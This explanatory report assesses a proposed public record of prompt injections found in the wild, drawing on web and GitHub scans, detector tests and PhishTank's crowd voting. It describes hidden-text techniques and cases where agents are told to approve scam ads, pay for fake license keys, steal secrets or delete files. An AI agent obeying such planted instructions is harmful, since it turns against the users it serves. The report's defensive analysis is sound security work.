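# What a public record of in-the-wild prompt injection attacks would need to work

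## Prompt injection and what a public record of it would be for

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The attacker writes text that gets the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022. The attacks can do more harm since then because many models now run as agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing, sending messages or running code. An attacker who hijacks an agent can make it send emails or delete files, not just give a bad answer.

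Researchers have begun scanning the web for such text and have found thousands of examples on live sites. One proposed response is a shared public collection of observed prompt injections (from here on, the record), similar to existing lists of phishing sites and software flaws. Whether the record would do more good than harm depends on who would read it and what exactly it would contain.

### One stream of text

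When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the page into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), which it passes to the model. Short markers in the sequence, called role tags, show which parts came from the user and which from a tool such as a web browser. The model then predicts what should follow.

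Nothing in that process forces the model to treat the page only as information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts language models with databases. A database engine executes instructions and stores data, and a programmer can make it impossible for the engine to run anything a visitor types into a form. A language model only predicts the next token, so no equivalent fix exists, and perhaps none ever will. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes role labels as a useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

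Still, developers train models to respect the tags. To find out why the tags fail, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The training text was identical web prose wrapped in different tags, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. For the passages of the model's own reasoning, the average probability the probe assigned to the reasoning role was 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags. The role the model assigned therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the tags.

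A sentence on a web page can pass for a user's request in the same way. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the probe measured the least confusion about roles, and 70% where it measured the most. The gardening figures come from one small open model and the leak tests from the researchers' own set-up, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current agents. But the mechanism complicates collecting attacks, because an injection needs no special syntax and can be any sentence that sounds as though the user might have said it.

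### Direct and indirect injection

A prompt injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model, for example to get a chatbot to break its rules. It is indirect when the attacker puts it in content that the model reads during a task, such as a web page, an email or a CV. An indirect attacker needs no access to the system, and the victim is a user who made an innocent request. A public record would cover almost only indirect injection, because direct attempts stay in chat logs that only the provider can see, whereas public web pages are open to anyone.

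A harmless example shows the steps.

1. A blogger publishes a post about mending bicycles. At the bottom, in white letters on a white background, the blogger adds a sentence asking AI systems to finish any summary with a recipe for flan.
2. A reader asks a browser assistant for a summary of the post.
3. The assistant's software fetches the page and strips out the formatting. The white lettering goes with it, so a sentence that no human visitor could see now looks like every other sentence on the page.
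4. The software places the post after the reader's request, in the same stream.
5. The model writes the summary. If it treats the sentence as part of the article, the reader notices nothing odd. If it treats the sentence as part of the request, the reader learns how to fix a puncture and then how to make custard.

Something very close to this has happened. The Daily Dot reported that a LinkedIn user named Mattis put a request for a flan recipe in his profile and received a recruiter's automated email containing one. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a similar prank from May 2026, in which a software developer got recruiters' bots to write in mock Old English and say "My Lord".

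The payload is the exact injected text together with any markup that hides it. In the blog post, it is the sentence about flan and the code that colours it white. An entry is everything the record stores about one injection, and a label is a judgement attached to an entry, such as malicious, defensive or harmless. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts flan requests in its lowest severity class. That rating depends on what the injection's author wanted, but every step above would be the same if the recipe request were replaced with a request to forward the reader's inbox.

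### Three grades of evidence

The phrase "in the wild" covers evidence of very different strength. From weakest to strongest, an injection can be called "found" if someone saw its text on a live page or in a real email, "delivered" if the text entered the input of a working agent's model, and "effective" if it changed what the agent did.

A scam page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025 sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page instructs any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text worked against an ad checker in real use, so the page counts only as an attack that has been found.

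A year later, Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, delivered a prompt injection to a developer's AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the developer's ordinary queries through the company's command-line tool began returning 7,153 bytes of English text instead of answers. The text included a request for the computer's login name, its IP address, the agent's own operating instructions and more. The developer supplied none of this information, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did.

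The flan email worked, and so did a much larger injection at an academic conference. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the PDFs sent to reviewers, so that a review written by a language model would carry subtle traces. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, from people who had agreed not to use these models. Many of the systems were probably just chatbots given a PDF, which are agents only in a loose sense, but the hidden text did change their output.

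A count at one grade is a very poor guide to the count at the next. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections in web pages and server responses. About half are in HTTP headers, the metadata a server sends before the page. An assistant that works from a page's extracted text never receives those headers, so at most about half of the injections found could reach it. How many actually reach it also depends on whether agents visit the pages at all.

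Delivery of an injection to a model is also weak evidence that the model followed it. The same researchers gave 13 models 100 of the texts in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all, asking for a summary of the page each time. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 0.2% of runs on the raw server response. Part of this twentyfold gap is an artefact, because a quarter of the runs on raw responses ended in errors when the input was too long for some models. The texts and models were the same, so the rest of the gap comes from a formatting step that the attacker does not control. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

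Multiplying 15,387 by 4% would not give a reliable count of working injections on the web, because the 4% comes from summaries, with no live agent and no tools. The product also ignores traffic, and one page that a million agents read matters more than ten thousand pages that none do. It is no easier to work out a success rate from effects. The 795 ICML cases don't yield one, because nobody knows how many reviewers rewrote the model's review before submitting it or gave the paper to a model that ignored the hidden text. The organisers think the method may catch only the most careless users.

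### What defenders, evaluators and attackers would take from it

Defenders, the people who build and protect agents, would want detection rules, blocking rules and training data. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles new attacks on the AI features of its office software. Staff gather attacks from several sources, including public disclosures. They reproduce each one, check for duplicates and sort the rest by impact and by technique, meaning the trick an injection relies on, whatever its wording. For urgent cases, Google can quickly add a blocking rule, such as a text pattern. Software then generates variants of the attacks. Engineers retrain their detectors on some variants and keep others out of training as a held-out set for testing.

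Blocking rules depend on exact wording, which quickly goes out of date. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can rephrase endlessly. Training needs variety, which a larger set of examples doesn't guarantee. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two automated attack tools on the same small model. One produced 7,132 working injections and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each set, and the copy trained on more examples was easier to attack. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked it in 47.5% of test tasks, against 27.5% for the other copy. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that this means 19 tasks against 11, out of 40 that the team had picked because simple attacks already worked on them. The pattern held in three of the four set-ups. The researchers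 attribute it at least partly to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. If the finding carries over from machine-made attacks to those on real websites, ten thousand sightings of one template (a wording reused with small changes) would be less useful to a defender than a few dozen entries that each rely on a different technique.

Evaluators test agents and their defences, and estimate how common attacks are. Their current tests are misleading. Liu's *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen detectors, which are small classifiers that screen text before the agent sees it. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless texts raised an alarm, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one public test set, BIPIA, but 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. At its default setting, PIGuard also flagged a plain message confirming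 a password change, and such false alarms would have stopped 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present.

To build realistic tests, an evaluator needs the page or tool output around each injection as well as the injected text, and plenty of ordinary material in the same format. The evaluator also needs some examples that detector makers have never seen, which a fully public record cannot provide for long. Estimating prevalence also requires knowing how many pages somebody examined, when, and of what kind.

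Attackers would use a public record to find prompts that work and to learn which ones get caught. The risk of copying seemed modest in April 2026, when Google published a scan of the public web that found no significant use of the data-theft prompts security researchers had published in 2025. That may have changed, since *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

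The feedback a public record gives attackers may matter more. An attacker usually has to refine an injection through failed attempts, and David C sees this as an opportunity for defenders because failures leave traces in the logs. A public record with dates would let the attacker look up which wordings had stopped working and avoid some of that exposure. Such information helps adaptive attackers a good deal, since they rewrite an attack after seeing how the defence responds. On agents that He and colleagues had hardened with their own method, pre-written injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who could revise for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks. The revising attackers worked only on the 40 weak spots, so the comparison somewhat overstates their advantage.

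These needs conflict over whether to publish the payload's exact text. Defenders need it to write blocking rules, but attackers can copy it. A vague description of the technique makes copying harder only by withholding detail that defenders could use.

### Four problems for a shared record

Label quality is how accurate the labels are and how much competent people would agree on them. Google found that most matches from a naive search were harmless, and many were articles about prompt injection. People can disagree even about a confirmed injection. Alibaba Cloud called its prompts a countermeasure against automated abuse, and researchers quoted in The Transmitter disagree over whether conferences should hide prompts in papers.

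Poisoning means submitting false reports, samples or votes to corrupt a shared data source. For example, a shopkeeper might report a rival's product page as an injection, hoping that agents everywhere will refuse to open it.

Disclosure timing is the choice of when to publish an entry. Publishing before defences are ready gives attackers a working payload, but delaying leaves other people's agents exposed to an attack that somebody already understands.

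Coverage bias is a systematic difference between the attacks a source records and the attacks that occur. Google's scan used Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that leaves out most social media, including LinkedIn, so the scan would have missed both the flan recipe and "My Lord".

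## What web scans of 2025 and 2026 found

The most detailed published search of the web for prompt injections, by Khodayari and colleagues, covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, each usually a single website). They processed about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which took four weeks. Running a language model over that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They collected phrases from research papers, company reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in other verbs and nouns until they had 3,963.

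The search produced 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. The team added 3,346 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 31,206 candidates.

### From 31,206 matches to 15,387 injections

A match is weak evidence of an attack, because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases. The team judged each match by whether the text works as an instruction to an automated reader or only quotes, describes or explains such an instruction.

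They grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page, so that they didn't have to read every match separately. They read 1,000 randomly chosen groups to learn what harmless matches look like, then copied each label to other matches with the same HTML tags, address parameters and site topic. For the rest, they opened representative pages in a browser, prioritized text that someone had tried to hide, and individually read each item that was still unresolved. They confirmed 15,387 injections.

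Only about half of the 15,387 were checked by hand. The team automatically accepted every match in an HTTP header, 7,887 in all, on the sensible assumption that standard headers have no reason to contain such phrases. Two reviewers divided up the other candidates, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each. The paper explains how they settled disagreements but not how often they disagreed, which anyone reusing the labels would most want to know.

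### Injections, pages and hosts

To measure repetition, the team replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders and grouped texts whose words mostly overlapped. This reduced the 15,387 injections to 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of all injections, and 144 appeared only once. Here are four of the ten most common templates.

| What the text asks an AI reader to do | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
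|---|---|---|---|
| Return random numbers | 3,504 | 2,722 | 373 |
| Tell a story about a given topic | 1,463 | 1,463 | 2 |
| Send the user to a named site | 1,262 | 359 | 1 |
| Repeat a fixed string without end | 1,023 | 1,019 | 1,018 |

The story template accounts for over 40% more injections than the endless string, but the endless string appears on about 500 times as many hosts. Neither count shows how many people were involved, which may be very few in both cases. The endless string appears on half of all affected hosts, and its totals almost exactly match those for one non-standard header, X-LLM, which had 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts. One operator with many servers, or one default setting in a piece of server software, could explain nearly all the endless-string injections.

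The total of 2,042 affected hosts also can't be used to estimate prevalence, because 1,757 of them came from Censys and Shodan, where the team searched for the phrases directly and so has no count of clean machines to compare with. Only the Common Crawl data, which supplied the other 285 hosts, can be used for that estimate. It contained injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. Counting injections instead of pages gives 10 per million, and counting hosts gives 11.

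These rates are easy to mix up. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. They found about 16 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI systems per million posts, which they call comparable to the web's "roughly 13 per million pages". But the 13 comes from dividing all 15,387 injections, including those from Censys and Shodan, by the number of pages in Common Crawl alone. Two-thirds of the GitHub finds are also notes that projects hide for their own agents, which hardly fit the usual meaning of injection. Without these notes, the GitHub rate is about 5 per million. Of the 43 finds that Nakibly and Babo classify as attacks, 11 were posted by a single account on one day.

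### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector scans a million web pages, 8 of which contain an injection. It catches all 8 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean pages. That is about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8 of its 1,008 alarms, or 0.8%, are correct. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than 8 clean pages in the million.

Current detectors fall far short of this. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project of the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, tested sixteen models on pages with and without injections. The clean pages were copies of infected pages with the injection removed, so they may be harder to judge than an average page. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of any general-purpose model, but it flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for the task flagged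 1.35% when it read the pages as HTML. At that rate, it would raise about 13,500 false alarms in a million pages containing 8 injections.

The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues did far better, wrongly flagging only about 9 clean pages per million. It matched 20,350 pages in Common Crawl, of which 9,676 held a real injection. It kept false flags this low by searching for phrases that people rarely use for anything else, so it missed injections worded in other ways. The team reports that 99% of the injections were attempts to override the model's task, but a very high figure was almost guaranteed because phrases for overriding a task were a main part of the search list.

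The same method failed on GitHub. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of posts with a similar list of 3,721 phrases. After they removed text from AI review tools and repository owners, 116 of the remaining 123 matches were false. Some were ordinary English, such as "new instructions", and others came from people reporting or discussing prompt injection, which programmers do a lot. Google had the same problem on the web. A typical false match there would be Unit 42's report, which opens with a notice telling AI agents not to obey its examples. To filter out such matches, Google searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each text fit the page's narrative or looked out of place, and gave the results to human reviewers. It published no counts for any stage.

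Nakibly and Babo searched for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents, rather than for particular phrases. Of 142.7 million posts, 4.9 million contained such text. One AI model narrowed these to 34,448, and a stronger one to 13,141. In most of those, the hidden text was standard text that GitHub had copied from a project's own forms into every new post. The researchers excluded these posts, since they would otherwise have blamed thousands of posters for words they never wrote. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 posts by hand and kept 2,281.

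The label "attack" was the least accurate. The models had applied it to 1,019 of the posts that people reviewed, and the reviewers confirmed 32 of them as attacks. The models had given another 11 real attacks a milder label. If a record had published these labels without human review, about 97% of its listed attacks would have been false, and it would have missed a quarter of the real ones.

### Attacks, defences and pranks

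Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Among offensive injections, they counted 8,894 meant to disrupt an AI system, 1,521 meant to improve somebody's reputation or sales, and 13 meant to steal data. Among defensive injections, they counted 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work and 3,096 meant to expose bots. The purpose of 2,632 was unclear.

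These numbers add up to far more than 15,387 because one injection can have several labels, and the overlap makes it harder to tell attack from defence. Nearly all the disruptive texts are instructions to produce nonsense, such as random numbers or one word repeated for ever. One example in the paper also sets terms for anyone who trains a model on the site, so its author was probably a publisher who wanted to deter scrapers.

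Some defensive injections are more inventive. A job advert may tell any AI writing an application to begin by admitting that it is a bot. Others ask the agent to fetch a particular address, so that the site's owner can see from the server log that an agent has visited. In Common Crawl, site operators had written 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job adverts, and under 2% were in comments and other posts by users. The textbook attack, in which someone slips a line into somebody else's page, therefore made up a small part of what this scan found.

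Google found a similar mix of pranks, attempts to boost a business in AI answers, and polite guidance on how to summarise a page, which it considers harmless. It also found efforts to keep agents out, one of which lures them to a page that never finishes loading. A few cases tried to steal data and some told agents to delete a user's files, but Google thinks most of these came from individuals experimenting or joking. It found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say how many pages it searched each time.

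Unit 42 used telemetry, the data that a security company's systems collect in use. It graded severity by the attacker's intent because, it explains, defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. The most common intents were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 gives no total, so 28.6% could mean 6 cases out of 21 or 6,000 out of 21,000.

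Because severity is graded by intent, a hidden comment telling the reader to delete its database also counts as critical, the highest grade, although Google judged a similar command, to delete a user's files, unlikely to succeed. Khodayari and colleagues class a joke asking for the word "cabbage" five million times as an offensive disruption, while Unit 42 classes it as a low-severity nuisance. The two teams also disagree on how often injections are hidden. Plain visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 5% of the injections in ordinary page elements were visible. It is hard to say who is closer to the truth without knowing which pages Unit 42's telemetry covers.

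The motive is much clearer for the scam page aimed at AI advert checkers. Its author tried 24 injections on one page and numbered some of them in the code. Some of the text had zero size or sat far off the screen, and some was encoded or repeated in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. One injection used punctuation meant to break out of the checker's data format and insert an approval. A script decoded another only after a delay, so that a quick security scan would finish first. Unit 42 counts 22 techniques in all and illustrates most of them with examples from this page. Ordinary injections seem to be much plainer, since 85% of the methods used to get a model to comply were simple social engineering, such as posing as an administrator.

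Nakibly and Babo count text as an attack if it tries to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, whoever wrote it. One project's lead developer hid an encoded instruction in the project's public description to make agents buy a crypto token. That counts as an attack under this rule, but a rule limited to text written by outsiders would miss it. A project's orders to its own agents do not count. Of the 2,281 instances they found, 43 were attacks, 374 steered what an agent wrote, 345 were defensive and 1,519 were notes a project had written for its own use. One defensive text told AI agents to leave alone the part of a form meant for humans, and another asked them to put robot emojis in the title.

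The victim rule doesn't settle every case on the open web, though. A publisher's hidden instruction to fill a summary with random numbers may deter a company that copies the site, but it also spoils the summary for a reader who only wanted to know what the page was about.

### How long injections stay up

Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of the pages already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. They conclude that injections are highly durable.

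However, the figures measure how old the injections were when the crawler found them, not how long injections last. A single snapshot is about twelve times as likely to include a text that stays up for a year as one that stays up for a month. The sample therefore misses most short campaigns, which may well be the criminal ones.

In January 2026 the team revisited the injections that had been in ordinary page elements and could no longer find 34% of them. Some adverts had expired, some forms had changed, and a few sites may have been showing automated visitors a different page. The 34% figure excludes headers, which probably change less often, so it doesn't directly contradict the 93% figure.

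Nakibly and Babo checked GitHub on 10 November 2026 and found 34 of the 43 attacks still in place, including some on projects run by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Defensive texts had lasted better, with 95% intact.

### What the scans miss

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers. Google said in April it was keeping social media for a separate study. None of these scans covers email, even though an agent with access to an inbox reads whatever strangers send. Chen and colleagues come closest to private material, because they started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. Their collection includes web apps and shared documents as well as public pages.

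Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase list may also miss injections in languages other than English. In 24.4% of the cases Chen and colleagues found, the injection and the page had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page wasn't. An English phrase list could still find those English injections. It would miss a Turkish injection on a Turkish page, and the filters that selected pages for Chen and colleagues may also have missed some injections like that.

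A text search also misses words inside images and text that a script assembles after the page loads, as on the scam page for advert checkers. The hardest case is a site that shows the injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents. Common Crawl would then store a clean page, and a person who visited the site to check would see a clean page too.

These gaps probably cause web scans to overstate the share of protests and jokes and understate the share of theft. A publisher who wants bots to stop copying will want all of them to read the text, while a thief targeting one company's agent has good reason to hide the text from everyone else.

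Attacks on GitHub give some support for this, since attackers there can write directly to a company's agent in public. Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets, whereas 13 of the 15,387 injections on the web attempted data theft. Nine of the 43 named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's configuration first. Google reported no attacks tailored this closely to their target. Statistical methods can estimate how many cases are missing from all of several overlapping lists, but these scans include no such estimate for injections.

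### Are the attacks "weaponized"?

Unit 42 writes that prompt injection on the web "is being actively weaponized". Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, uses nearly the same words about ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases. Both are right if "weaponized" means that people have built injections intended to do harm, but neither report has evidence that the injections work on real agents. All their cases are injections that somebody found on a page. Unit 42 uses the heading "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", although it knows of no confirmed bypass.

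Sewani says that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but does not identify any agent that did so. Several of the ten cases don't look much like crime. One tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", which is what players hunt for in hacking puzzles, and another tells them to write a poem about corn. The one Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as cover, but it may be a joke. A hidden line that sends users to the site's own address closely resembles the template that Khodayari and colleagues counted 1,262 times on one host. Sewani also suggests that shared templates are a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found far more sharing but say that their data does not show coordination. Copying and pasting would explain the sharing just as well.

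Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* has better evidence of criminal intent. The security company found a site posing as documentation for a Python library that does not exist. Hidden text and search-engine data on the site tell an AI coding assistant that it can fix an error by paying $3 for a licence key. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. One of those sites is a running shoe shop that Unit 42 had already listed as a separate case. Unit 42 and Forcepoint also both list a page that asks for $5,000 through PayPal. Anyone who added up the companies' reports would count the shop and the PayPal page twice. A shared record could prevent this, and could also show that the shop belonged to a larger operation, which readers of Unit 42's report alone would not know.

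Zscaler then built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it on the fake documentation with 26 different models, four of which paid. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but it is a laboratory result, and no real money was involved. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site's price. Even a payment of the right size would be weak evidence that an agent had paid, because the site offers the same fake key to human visitors.

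Other laboratory results are mostly lower. In the 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6%. Three small models account for 50 of the 81, and the two commercial models followed it 5 times in 800 runs. The team drew its 100 texts from a list in which each distinct wording appeared once, so a line found on one page was as likely to be selected as a line found on a thousand. The models also had no tools, so they could not have made a payment when a text asked for one.

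Chen and colleagues tested agents that had tools, using injections copied unchanged from real pages. Across seven models, the injections worked on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks, and far more often once an attacker could revise them. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

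Only Chen and colleagues have large-scale evidence that injections reach working agents. They started with 1,092,957 different pages that a browser agent's own filters had flagged as suspicious. Three AI models each voted twice on every page, and 58,036 pages (5.3%) got at least four of the six votes, enough to count as containing an injection. That percentage measures how often the filters were right. It can't be converted into a rate of injections among all the pages the agent read, because Chen and colleagues don't report that total. The filters may also have stopped some pages before the agent's main model read them. The study did not cover what the agents did next in real use.

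Retellings tend to overstate the evidence. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, covered Zscaler's findings under a headline that doesn't mention the sandbox. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, goes further. It reports "financial losses" and classes the case as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential", although Zscaler had not identified any victims.

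## PhishTank and labelling by public vote

The teams that ran these scans labelled their own finds. A shared record would also take reports from strangers, and somebody would have to decide which to believe. PhishTank, a free public list of phishing sites, has left that decision to its users since 2006. A phishing site is a fake web page, often a copy of a bank's, that tricks visitors into entering passwords or card numbers.

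### How a report becomes a verdict

A registered user submits a suspicious web address to PhishTank, and other registered users look at the page and vote on whether it is phishing. When researchers studied the site in 2007, it hid the running tally from each user until that user had voted, so that early votes could not influence later ones. Once a submission has enough votes, PhishTank publishes the verdict, and security companies can download the confirmed addresses. The number of votes needed depends on the voters' history and is always more than one, according to PhishTank's *FAQ*.

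Moore and Clayton (2008), in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, examined 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007. In 24,254 cases, the site went offline before voting finished. The study counted 3,798 participants and 881,511 votes, or about five for each completed submission.

PhishTank's 25 moderators, many of them chosen from its busiest voters, cast 74% of the votes, or about 26,000 each. Other voters averaged about 60. Two anti-phishing organisations supplied more than 60% of the submissions by passing on their own unchecked lists.

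The number of votes per user followed a power law, with a few users voting far more than the rest. Among users who had cast at least 30 votes, the share who had cast more than *x* was close to (*x*/30)^−0.646. By that formula, 23% of them cast more than 300 votes and 5% cast more than 3,000. Losing a few moderators could therefore have left a long backlog, and one very active saboteur could have done a lot of damage, even in a crowd of nearly four thousand.

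### Accuracy and delay

Voters rejected 3% of the submissions they ruled on. Most of these look like honest mistakes. Some people sent in every link from their spam folder, and others reported scams that were not phishing. The rejection rate fell with experience, from 44% for people who submitted only one address to 30% for those who submitted between 2 and 10, 17% for those who submitted between 11 and 100, and 1.2% for the top submitters.

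Users with fewer than 100 submissions sent in less than 7% of all addresses but 60% of the invalid ones. Still, roughly three-quarters of the addresses they sent were real phishing sites, so a list that refused their submissions would miss thousands of these sites.

PhishTank's voters sometimes reached the wrong verdict. When somebody disputed a verdict, PhishTank could restart the vote and replace the old result, leaving no public trace. Moore and Clayton noticed this partway through their study and began rechecking every entry periodically. They found 42 reversals. In 39 of these, voters had wrongly listed a site as phishing, and 30 of those sites belonged to legitimate banks and other businesses. The main addresses of eBay and two American banks were among them. In the other three cases, voters had cleared a real phishing site.

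The researchers counted 42 errors in about 176,000 verdicts, which would be an excellent result if the count were complete. It includes only errors that somebody challenged and that the researchers caught. A bank will complain if it is listed as a fraud, but a criminal whose site has been cleared will keep quiet, so the count probably misses a larger share of wrongly cleared sites (three counted) than of wrongly listed ones (39 counted).

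Voting was also slow. The median time to a verdict was about 15 hours, and the mean was 46. The researchers compared PhishTank with a security company whose own staff judged each site, and whose list overlapped only partly with PhishTank's. When both lists had the same ordinary phishing site, PhishTank received it on average 11 minutes before the company did but confirmed it 16 hours after. The company took 8 seconds to confirm a site. This probably understates the time its staff spent, since an employee may often have looked at the page first, then entered and confirmed the address in one step, but an extra minute or two would hardly change the comparison.

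### The arithmetic of voting

The usual argument for voting is that a group corrects its members' mistakes. Suppose five people vote, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- all five are right: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%

These add up to 99.1%, so five fairly careless voters make one very reliable one.

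The calculation assumes that voters' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that every voter misjudges the same 5% of pages, such as the real login page of a small credit union that uses an unfamiliar web address. Each voter can still be right 90% of the time overall, by making separate mistakes on about 5% of the other pages. The majority is then right only 94.9% of the time, and a thousand voters could not raise that above 95%.

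Moore and Clayton looked for shared mistakes among PhishTank's users. PhishTank published who had voted on each submission and how many votes each side received, but not how each user had voted. The researchers therefore called a vote "in conflict" if the submission had votes on both sides, and a user "high-conflict" if most of that user's votes were in conflict. There were 93 high-conflict users. For each pair of these users, the researchers counted the submissions on which both had voted. Two people who pick *a* and *b* submissions at random from a total of *T* should have about *ab*/*T* in common. Summed over all pairs, the overlap expected by chance was 0.225, and the actual overlap was 254.

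Earlier figures from Moore and Clayton's December 2007 draft are also in circulation. The draft reported 413 shared votes where 4.66 were expected by chance, a ratio of about ninety. Moore and Clayton then corrected the formula, and the published ratio is over a thousand.

Even the corrected comparison overstates the effect. High-conflict users by definition voted mostly on disputed submissions, which were only about 3% of the total, and people choosing from a small pool are more likely to pick the same items. If the 93 had voted only on disputed submissions, the expected overlap would rise about 33-fold, to 7.5, which is still far below 254. But the 254 also includes pairs who voted on opposite sides, so it shows that these users tended to vote on the same pages and only suggests that they made the same mistakes. The researchers think shared honest mistakes are the most likely explanation,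 although the users could also have been working together or been one person.

The reversals are more direct evidence. Of the 42 wrong verdicts, 12 were originally unanimous. If five voters were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, only about one wrong verdict in 860 would be unanimous. Some of PhishTank's verdicts may have rested on two or three votes, which makes unanimous errors more likely, but 12 in 42 is far higher than 1 in 860.

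Replacing the crowd with AI models does not remove the problem. In *GuardPhish* (2026), five models voted on whether each of about 70,000 prompts was phishing. Each model judged every prompt three times and gave the same answer each time in 98.7% of cases, so the models were consistent, but the repeated judgments added almost no new information. The models wrongly flagged between 5% and 26% of the legitimate prompts, largely because those prompts discussed phishing to teach people about it or defend against it.

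A majority vote won't reliably remove a shared mistake like that. Five human experts settled the 4% of prompts on which the models reached no consensus, but they would not have seen a prompt that most of the models had misjudged in the same way. Each model agreed with 86% to 97% of the final labels, but this is weak evidence that the labels are right, because the models' own votes had decided nearly all of them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues collected six votes per page from only three models, which is closer to three opinions than to six.

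### Two kinds of attacker

Moore and Clayton also considered dishonest voters, and describe two kinds of attacker. A selfish attacker runs phishing sites and votes to clear them, but will vote against other criminals' sites to look respectable. An undermining attacker wants people to stop trusting PhishTank, and so submits legitimate sites and votes to list them as phishing. PhishTank's users had listed eBay by accident, so a deliberate campaign to list legitimate sites might not have been very hard.

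The study did not identify any vote-rigging. Its evidence that attackers would have a motive to rig votes is that they had recently flooded several anti-phishing websites with traffic to knock them offline.

The obvious way to rig a vote is a Sybil attack, in which one person registers many fake identities. If two of five equally weighted voters were fake, the chance of a wrong verdict would rise from under 1% to 27%, because all three honest voters would have to be right to outvote them. With three fake accounts, the attacker would have a majority and could decide every verdict.

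The simplest defence is to limit how much any one user can do. But PhishTank depended on people who voted tens of thousands of times, so a low limit would have hurt its most active volunteers most and done little to stop an attacker with many accounts. Even a rule of one person, one vote could fail, because phishing gangs often control networks of hijacked computers and can vote from all of them.

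If PhishTank instead ignored anyone who had made more than a fixed number of mistakes, it could exclude people who do a great deal of good work, because they also make many mistakes. The account with the most invalid submissions, 578, was also the top submitter, with 93,588 addresses in all and an error rate of about 0.6%.

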